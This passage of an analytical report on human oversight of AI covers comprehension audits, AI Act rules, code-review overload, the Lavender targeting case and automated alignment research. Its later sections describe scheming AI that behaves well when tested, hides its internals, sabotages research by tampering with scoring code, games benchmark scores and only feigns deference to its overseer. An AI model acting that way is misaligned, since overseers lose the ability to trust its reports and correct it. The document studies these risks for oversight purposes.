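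- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Much of this is general understanding of the system, which an overseer could acquire in training. For example, interpreting a risk score of 0.8 correctly means knowing what 0.8 stands for, which takes less understanding than knowing whether it is the right score for this person. But monitoring for malfunctions can require knowing whether the score is right, because an unusually good answer and a faulty one may look alike to someone who could not have produced either.

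Sterz and colleagues criticise the mix of very concrete demands, such as a stop button, and very vague ones. They expect that the courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. That will take longer than planned, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

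Data protection law takes a different approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Baum and Laux explain the difference by the person's causal role. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human contribution without which there is no decision. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person outside the process who can correct it. They compare her to a switch, since the process runs without her unless she intervenes.

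A gate does not have to involve any understanding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it. The document says it offers no legal interpretation, so this describes what happens without settling what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice has moved in a similar direction. Baum and Laux note that it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

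Suppose a bank uses a system that predicts defaults better than any loan officer, and an officer has to approve each refusal. If she agrees because the system is usually right, the EDPS would treat the process as automated in effect. To contribute something, she needs a reason of her own. She might have information the system lacks, for example that a debt on a customer's record belongs to someone else with the same name.

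American weapons policy avoids the word "control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't say what anyone must understand about a particular target, and a commander can exercise judgment in deciding where to send the weapon. Trabucco says that disagreement over terms between the United States and its partners has stalled efforts to put meaningful human control into practice.

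The United Nations has not settled the matter either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

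Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the procedure.

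The UN's disarmament chief said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and repeated its proposal to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make human understanding a legal requirement, because it would forbid any weapon whose behavior nobody could predict, even one more accurate than a soldier.

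### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, he reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and approved its wide use.

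The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from a list of approvals, because the list would look the same under either account.

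If the report is right, the short time alone does not make the approvals inadequate. The factory worker needed less than a second because the danger was in plain view. An officer cannot see in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group, and knowing his sex helps little. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and that the only women are 10 of those 100. An officer who rejects only the women approves 990 people, of whom 90, or 9.1%, are not militants. His check removes one error in ten and catches none of the errors among the men.

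The practice would not satisfy most of these accounts. Article 36 requires the officer to know why the system suggested the target, and he would not. He would be pressing a button because a computer indicated it, which Roff and Moyes do not consider meaningful control. He would have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access to only one kind of mistake. Article 14 of the AI Act would not apply, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

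The people who approved the system's wide use reportedly knew its error rate. If they also understood its limits and their own responsibility, the tracing condition was satisfied.

It is less clear whether the system tracked the relevant reasons. According to the report, the system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name, because they resembled militants in the data. This resembles the example of the classifier and the snow. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be bad. In their example, a commander seeking military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and they count the weapon as under meaningful human control. If commanders knew that one marked person in ten was not a militant and accepted this, the system may have been responding to their reasons.

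On this theory, the reported killings could have been under meaningful human control and still wrong. The theory would identify the people to hold responsible, but it would not have made any officer check a name more carefully.

### The least that each standard demands

| Standard | Who must understand, and when | The least they must understand | Could a system far more capable than its overseers meet it? |
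|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Operator and planners, before an attack | Why the system suggested this target, and what the strike will do | Only if it gives reasons they can check |
| Roff and Moyes | Commander, before each attack | What the weapon will do in this place and period | Yes, if she keeps both narrow enough |
| Tracking | Nobody, for a single output | That the system's behaviour changes with the relevant reasons | Perhaps, but people might be unable to show it |
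| Tracing | At least one designer or user, usually beforehand | What the system can do, its possible effects and her own responsibility | Only if people limit what it can affect |
| Sterz and colleagues | Overseer, while she can still act | That there is a risk, and what would reduce it | Only for risks that she can recognise, alone or with help |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer, during use | The system's limits, what its outputs mean and signs of malfunction | Yes on a lenient reading, doubtful if "effectively" is strict |
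| Data protection law, as the EDPS describes oversight | Person deciding, before the decision takes effect | Some reason to agree besides the machine's verdict | Where she knows something that it doesn't |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators, at no fixed moment | Nothing specific | Yes |

The American standard sets no minimum level of understanding, so a developer could meet it with a system of any capability. The capability gap most threatens the standards that concern a particular output. When the gap is wide, those standards can be met only if the system, or an assistant, can give reasons that the overseer can check, which debate also requires.

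People can also meet Roff and Moyes' standard and tracing despite a wide gap in understanding by restricting where a system operates and what it can reach until someone understands the possible effects. They then lose some of the uses for which they wanted a more capable system. A weapon confined to an empty sea is easier to control than one over a city, but it can't do the same job. Once people carry out a plan for the national electricity grid, they can't confine it at all.

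Tracing also requires less than it first appears to, since one person "in the position to understand" is enough. An organisation could claim that its chief engineer is in that position without checking what he understands. To make the claim checkable, it would have to name him and ask him what the system would do in cases where the answer is known, which is already a test of understanding.

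## Too much to read, lost skill and tests of understanding

A chief engineer can pass a test of understanding only on work he has had time to look at. Most arguments for a limit on oversight concern work that is too hard to follow, but people can run out of time to review work that they could easily understand. Suppose the online shop hires a senior engineer who catches 95% of faulty changes if he spends two hours on each. With twenty hours a week, he can review ten changes. If the coding system starts producing forty a week, he can review ten of them, picked at random, and approve the rest unread. He will then catch only about 24% of the faulty changes, even though the changes are no harder and he reads code as well as before.

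In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield argue that the volume of output may overwhelm human oversight of AI research long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. This holds only for overseers who can follow each output, which the shop manager can't. Volume also seems easier to deal with, because the shop could hire three more engineers.

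### What companies report and what researchers counted

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude "led" 26% of its research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all of that without understanding the work. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. Google and OpenAI have made similar claims about their code, also from their own counts.

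In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, with independent access to the company's records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it. Output had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools and kept rising with continued use.

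The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Because the company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit how much its engineers used the tools, He and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound for other companies.

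The share of merged changes that the company later reversed or repaired stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or human review had never caught much. But this share includes only faults that somebody noticed, and a leak of card numbers can go unnoticed for a long time. The company was also merging twice as many changes, so a flat share means about twice as many faults.

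Most developers now use AI to review code as well as write it. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because they had too much to read, but the results did not support the idea that it solves this problem. AI reviewers also write comments, and 89% of respondents said they check whether these are valid.

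Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects using public records from 2,135 open-source repositories (shared stores of code) belonging to 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 → June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed, early 2024 → June 2026 |
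|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% → 79% | 4.0 → 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none detected → 71% | none detected → 1.4 |
| Accounts that merged 300 or more in a quarter | about 50% → 20% | about 1.8 → 0.8 |

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. In the first row, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The rate for the accounts in the last row fell to 20%, but only to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. A careful reader may leave no comments, so the records are evidence of thinner attention but do not measure understanding.

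### The practice that automation removes

Hiring more engineers to review code works only if enough people have the skill to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when something goes wrong. But people stay in practice and keep track of the system's state by doing that routine work, so the more the machine can do, the less prepared they are for its rare failures.

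If the shop's engineer spends two years approving code and writing none, he may no longer catch 95% of faults even with two hours for each change. The excess volume would then have made the work too difficult for him, and restoring his time would not immediately solve the problem.

His successor may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin report randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers with a weaker grasp of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these abilities. The experiments involved people learning something new, so they do not show that experts lose skills they already have.

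In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers, most with years of experience, how they supervise AI agents that plan and carry out programming tasks themselves. To change something as small as a font size, one developer spent a long time working out how the code was organised, because an agent had written it. Others said they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts too.

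To save time, developers judged an agent's work by its plan, relied on tests or skimmed the output. They also trusted agents most readily in the areas they knew least. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but his review could catch errors only if he knew enough Go to recognise them.

Some developers did read and understand every line of code that others would build on. Many also tried to prevent errors by listing actions the agent must never take, agreeing on a plan with it or giving it small tasks that were easy to test. These precautions let people use their judgement where they still have it, but only if the agent follows the plan. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for one company. They show that experienced people take these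 shortcuts, but not how often they miss faults as a result.

### A minimum level of understanding

If understanding declines gradually, organisations need to know when too little is left. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a *capability–comprehension gap*, in which people's results with AI help improve while their own understanding gets worse. They propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding needed for meaningful oversight, and suggest regular checks without AI help to see whether overseers meet it.

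Experimenters could look for a minimum level of understanding below which an overseer's approvals are rubber stamps. They would test how well each overseer understands a system without help, then use planted errors to measure the overseer's catch rate d and false alarm rate f. If there is a minimum, d − f will stay near zero up to some test score and rise after that. If d − f rises steadily from the lowest scores, there is no natural minimum, and organisations will have to choose a pass mark according to how many errors they can tolerate.

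The threshold would probably differ between tasks and between kinds of error, and it would depend on whether overseers have help. The shop manager would fail an unaided test on the refund code, but an assistant could help her catch the leak. Testing her without help is still useful because the assistant may miss the leak, leaving her with only her own knowledge. Experimenters could measure how well overseers find errors with and without help by planting some errors that the assistant reports and others that it misses.

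### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for companies that use AI to develop AI. A *comprehension audit* examines whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, whereas ordinary audits examine a company's products or paperwork. Nobody has tried one yet, but it would go as follows.

1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge learn the company's systems from the inside and follow its code and experiments as they appear.
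2. They select a *contribution*, such as an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of pull requests. The auditors choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in the amount of code with few review comments.
3. They study the contribution without telling the people responsible, who then get short notice of a meeting.
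4. For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer.
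6. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the contribution, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The company can appeal, but the pause continues meanwhile.

The contributors do not have to understand everything equally well.

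| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour |

A fictional example in the proposal shows why auditors need follow-up questions. A team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could be ranked best using scores it never produced, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although a colleague had reviewed every pull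 request and all the automatic checks had passed.

In another invented case, an engineer cannot explain why a test score jumped by six points in one run. He repeated the run, used the second result and recorded the problem as unresolved. He passes despite his flawed reasoning because he recognises, under questioning, what he has not established, so a team can pass an audit even when its work is wrong.

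Auditors cannot examine everything. If a share p of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability q is

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If 5% would fail, it takes 90. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing its grasp of its work in general, but they will probably miss any particular dangerous contribution. At a company with 1,000 contributions a quarter, 17 audits would reach fewer than one in fifty.

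### Coaching, incomprehensible work and model internals

Staff could prepare for an audit by having an AI system explain the work to them the day before. The short notice limits this, and auditors also look for records showing that somebody understood the work when they approved it. But an AI system can write convincing records, so the follow-up questions are probably the better safeguard, because it is hard to rehearse answers to questions that depend on earlier answers. Anyone who can answer such questions for ninety minutes probably does understand the work by then. But that understanding comes too late to keep a flaw out of a model that has already been trained, and the company may have to train the model again.

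The auditors also have to understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer. They may prepare with AI tools, and if those tools have the same blind spots as the system that wrote the code, everyone present could miss a fault. The auditors may also depend on the company for income or continued access, which gives them a reason to pass doubtful answers.

If no person can understand a contribution's design or code, it fails the audit and stays paused until somebody can. This rule makes human understanding a limit on the company's work, but audits don't raise the level of work that people can oversee. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit unless there is a strong case that AI systems can safely improve themselves without human oversight. A company would have to give up useful methods that its staff could not explain, while a competitor without audits kept using them. A voluntary scheme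 would therefore probably weaken just as the work became hard to understand. Bodkin and colleagues recognise the competitive pressure and favour a legal requirement in the longer run.

The exemption for model internals is harder to defend. Under it, staff do not have to understand the causes of a model's behaviour better than the industry generally does. Without the exemption, nearly every contribution to a large model would fail, because nobody can fully explain how such models work. But with the exemption, a team could pass by explaining every line of its training code and every test result, even while the model it had trained was deceiving its developers. The standard is also relative, so if understanding declined across the industry, each team would have to understand less.

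The limited tier is still worth checking, because an AI system trying to sabotage research could tamper with the code that scores experiments, and staff who understood that code would be more likely to notice. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a safety brake that would not make automated AI research safe. The limited tier leaves out the question that matters most for a misaligned model, so passing an audit should not count as evidence on that question.

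### Measures of the oversight gap

Companies could also track whether oversight is keeping up without questioning their staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check and more subtle errors. It could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs of what they do, and people with fewer routine tasks have more time to check. The two amounts have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. The paper proposes 14 measures to read together, several of them about oversight.

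| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads, as Anthropic reports it | How much work there is to oversee | Whether anyone understands it |
| Time researchers spend reviewing AI work | How much attention people give it | Whether they catch anything |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Where people have a say | Whether their approval is a rubber stamp |
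| Staged sabotage by an AI system | How often a company's checks detect it | Whether systems would try it unprompted |
| Real attempts at sabotage | How often systems try and people notice | Attempts that nobody notices |
| Defects, sorted by how much review the work had | Whether reviewed work turns out better | Defects that nobody finds |
| Comprehension audits | Whether somebody can explain the work | Whether the work is right |

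The defect counts come closest to measuring the gap itself, but they take the most effort to collect and arrive late. They can also mislead, because if a company sends its riskiest work to human reviewers, reviewed work may have more defects than unreviewed work even if the reviewers are good. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary work would avoid this problem. Staged sabotage gives earlier warning, but Bodkin and colleagues object that, as described, it mainly tests automated checks rather than what people understand.

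Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much their AI systems do and how often people step in, but neither has named a value at which it would slow down. By contrast, a failing grade on a comprehension audit stops the work. The proposed pilot would need about 1,000 hours of auditors' time for 22 audits, or roughly 45 hours each, so most contributions would still depend on signs of attention that take less time to check, such as review comments. The pilot would also test whether these signs predict gaps in understanding, if it found enough gaps to tell.

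## Keeping control without understanding each output

A comprehension audit stops a piece of work when nobody can explain it. Other proposals let such work go ahead and have people judge what the output does, the process that produced it, or the AI systems used to check it. The most cautious proposal limits AI systems to a level of capability, or to tasks, that people can still judge.

### Judging effects

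The shop manager can test the new refund code on a few customers, as in a drug trial, and judge it by what it does without reading the six thousand lines, while keeping the old code ready. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a good future with superintelligent AI, compares people in this position to wizards, who need to know what a spell does to their surroundings but not how it works.

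This works only if people ask about things they understand. The essay's example is a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. They hardly discuss what the lines are for, the one subject they know. The manager would make the same mistake if she told the coding system which database to use. She should instead ask for refunds that arrive within a day and never arrive twice. She also has to know what an ordinary week of refunds looks like, what would count as harm, and how to undo a change.

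The approach fails when harm comes late, stays hidden or is permanent. Suppose a fault takes six months to show and the shop approves one change a week. By the time anyone notices, 26 later changes are in use and some depend on the faulty one, so undoing it has become a large job. If the code leaks card numbers, withdrawing it doesn't undo the leak. Small steps can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. If the shop moves one kind of record a week to a new system, it can reverse any single move, but after a year the staff may have forgotten how to run the old system.

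So before each step, somebody has to predict whether the shop could reverse it and whether harm would show in time, even though nobody has read the code. This is often easier than judging the code itself, because an engineer can limit what the code is able to affect, but it gets harder as a system's actions have wider effects.

### Judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can try to follow its claims, or she can look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because he doubts that Bob could make up such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily make it up,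 so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

An overseer's knowledge of the process therefore affects how much she can rely on her own checks. An engineer who catches most honest mistakes may miss most deliberately hidden faults. He can't tell from the code he approves which kind it contains, so he needs to know something about whoever wrote it.

For AI systems, Carlsmith suggests two sources of such evidence: the system's behaviour and its internals. If people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train a system on level one and test it on level two, and the result is some evidence about level three. Researchers who could see from a system's internals what it was trying to do might have strong evidence that it was trying to do good work, even where they could not grade the work. Weaker tools might still rule out some kinds of deception. People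 would still have to understand why success on the tests should carry over to level three, but not the level-three answers themselves.

A system that recognises a test can make this evidence unreliable by behaving well during the test. Carlsmith accepts that a *scheming* system, which covertly pursues aims of its own, could do this, and that a capable enough one might disguise its internals too. According to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI has found that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Training may make the problem worse. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Test results would then improve while becoming less informative.

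Outsiders also have to judge the testers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. It adds that Anthropic itself has argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations.

### Handing the judgement to trusted AI systems

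If the manager approves whatever the reviewing system recommends, she may still be justified in deferring to it if she has good independent grounds to trust it. On a larger scale, AI reviewers would read everything, and people would judge the reviewers by planting errors, keeping records and investigating cases where reviewers from different makers disagree. Trusting the first such reviewer is a separate problem, since no trusted system yet exists to evaluate it. People would still have to understand which kinds of work a reviewer's record covers and decide what the reviewer should look for.

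*Automation collapse*, a post about automating alignment research, raises the most serious objection. It considers a plan in which an AI controller works out how to train other systems and people check the results by experiment. To be confident in the outcome, people could find out afterwards what the controller did and why the result should be safe, but this brings back the limit they were trying to avoid. Otherwise, they need good reason to trust the whole arrangement, including the controller, its tests and the systems it trains. In that case they already have a recipe for a capable and safe AI system, which is what they wanted the controller to find.

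This objection is strong for open-ended research and much weaker for narrow work. The shop needs to trust its reviewer only on refund code, and it can test the reviewer on that code with planted leaks.

### Building only what people can judge

The remaining reply is to keep the overseen system below the oversight threshold. Developers can hold back more capable systems or restrict what they may do. OpenAI does some of both. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training, held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra and begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its principle is that its ability to understand, align and secure models must stay ahead of their capabilities. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board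 but speaks for himself, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters most.

OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases. A developer that stayed strictly within what people can oversee would face a growing delay. Suppose unrestrained capability rises by 15 points a year on some scale, while the oversight threshold rises by 5. After three years, the restrained developer is at 15 points, a level its rivals passed two years earlier. After six years, it is four years behind. If the threshold had a hard ceiling, the developer's progress would eventually stop.

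The restraint also fails if others don't share it. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, sees a growing consensus for pacing but notes that stronger competition from Google and Meta may complicate it. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important but worries that a lot of it, such as a sustained global pause, will be hard to achieve. If even AI researchers as good as the best people could not solve alignment, he would fall back on enhancing human researchers, for example by running copies of human brains on computers. That might raise the threshold, but he fears it would take longer than a short pause would allow.

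People would also have to know their threshold for each task. They can estimate it for systems they already have, but have to extrapolate for the next one.

### A safety assessment written by AI

An AI company might use its current system to do most of the research on whether a new system is safe to deploy, and to write most of the report. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute model this as a series of agents. People and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1 and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan depends on each increase in capability being small enough for the current agent to handle.

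At first, people set the research goals and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents invent the research methods and write more and more of the assessment, while people read the results much as a funding body does.

Bowkis and colleagues leave aside agents that sabotage research. They also leave aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since people would then know they had failed. They are worried about an assessment that is convincing and wrong. Their abstract gives four reasons why such errors may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

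- training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice;
- agents make mistakes that people would not, such as giving away the purpose of a test in a file name that the tested model can read;
- the research may depend on arguments that people cannot follow;
- agents share weights, data and training, so their errors tend to coincide.

The last of these can ruin an assessment even if every study in it is sound on its own terms. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose people start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is honest as it is if the agent is scheming. Ten independent results would cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there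 is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same ten results as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers based on that theory could not bring it below that.

Judging effects helps little here. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, but their error did little harm before later experiments and theory corrected it. A company that deploys a scheming agent because of a bad assessment may not get a chance to correct its mistake. It can deploy the agent in stages, but a scheming agent could behave well until the stakes were high.

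Judging the process helps more. The company can test Agent N on research problems that people solved after its training data ended, to see how often its conclusions are right. But nobody has a confirmed assessment of a system more capable than people, so the company can't test Agent N on that task. Copies of Agent N would add little as reviewers, and reviewers from another company may share some of its blind spots.

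Smaller steps in capability would keep Agent N+1 closer to what people and Agent N can assess. But halving the size of each step doubles the number of assessments, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk per assessment by more than half.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do the hard-to-check parts of this work reliably the first time, and they see two ways to achieve this. The first is generalisation, which means training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals dishonesty. The agent would inherit any flaws in those tests. The second is scalable oversight, which would break the assessment into smaller questions. Some of those would still be matters of judgement, such as how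 well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to Agent N+1. Existing protocols, including debate, also have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

One suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read themselves. The agent would be scored by how well a second agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body from those few studies. But an error that ran through all the original research would probably survive, because the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions.

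### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic's 2026 experiments give reason for more optimism about part of this work. In April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. They scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

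In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on several tests whose questions they never saw. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

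| Task | Comparison | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model on a weak model's answers, share of the gap recovered | 23%, two researchers in seven days | 97%, in five days for about $18,000 |
| Reducing deception, share of the gap to a perfect score closed | 20%, human researchers | 85% |
| Aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, score in a simulated audit | 72%, the released model | 65%, in about 60 hours |

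The deception figures come from Anthropic's own summary. The human figure comes from 28 safety researchers who each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable.

The last row is closest to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, because the model doing the research, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly less capable than the one it was improving. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the gap between the two models was tiny (156 versus 158 on one index), and the comparison covers only the ten problems.

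In a blog version of the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. People had chosen the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate, so they were judging the tests instead of the fixes and could still make mistakes. For example, the check for damage to a model's general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 points, and the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten runs.

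A high score also may not reflect a real improvement. When the April team tried one of its agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was within the margin of error. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the team had predicted. In the August runs, a monitor flagged cheating in 2.4% of attempts. None of those became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

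These results do not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite when they warn that their own findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. A safety assessment depends on failures that nobody has thought to test for, and on whether a fix will last. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models among the questions that are hard to turn into a score. Automated researchers can therefore produce much more of the evidence in an assessment without making it easier to decide what to conclude from it. They could, however, give people more time to make that decision.

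So far, people can also understand what the agents find. The April team spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than it would have spent inventing them. The team expects the agents' ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward only the score, and it suggests training agents to be understandable. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results.

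### Alice and SuperMind

*What Success Might Look Like* describes a fictional chief executive, Alice, who is in charge of work she could never follow. Her company's AI, SuperMind, is far more capable than she is. Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night preparing interactive models of what the company is doing and how it will affect people. In the morning Alice questions him for hours, and they settle on the key decisions for her to make. One of the company's projects is a huge data centre under a mountain range. Alice knows what a data centre is for, although she could not understand the equipment in this one.

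AI systems from another company check Bob's work and question him about his intentions. A human liaison officer, Charlie, also questions him, but Charlie could not catch an AI that set out to deceive him, so the essay relies on other AIs for that. The essay raises the question of what would make Alice's control real, but it offers no evidence that anyone could reach her position, because it assumes that people have solved the technical problem of making such systems follow instructions.

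A second Alice might have a SuperMind with aims of its own that defers to her only on matters that don't affect those aims. She would see equally good demonstrations, ask the same questions and get the same polite compliance. Alice therefore can't tell from what she experiences at her desk whether she is in control.

The difference is what would happen if Alice refused something that SuperMind was convinced was right. She could test this by sometimes rejecting a plan that Bob strongly recommends and having outsiders confirm that the work stopped. This would expose a system that ignores her, but not one that obeys until a refusal would seriously hinder its goals. Confidence about that case would have to come from how people built and tested SuperMind while they could still check its work. Even if SuperMind tracked her reasons, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, she would have to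 take this largely on trust.

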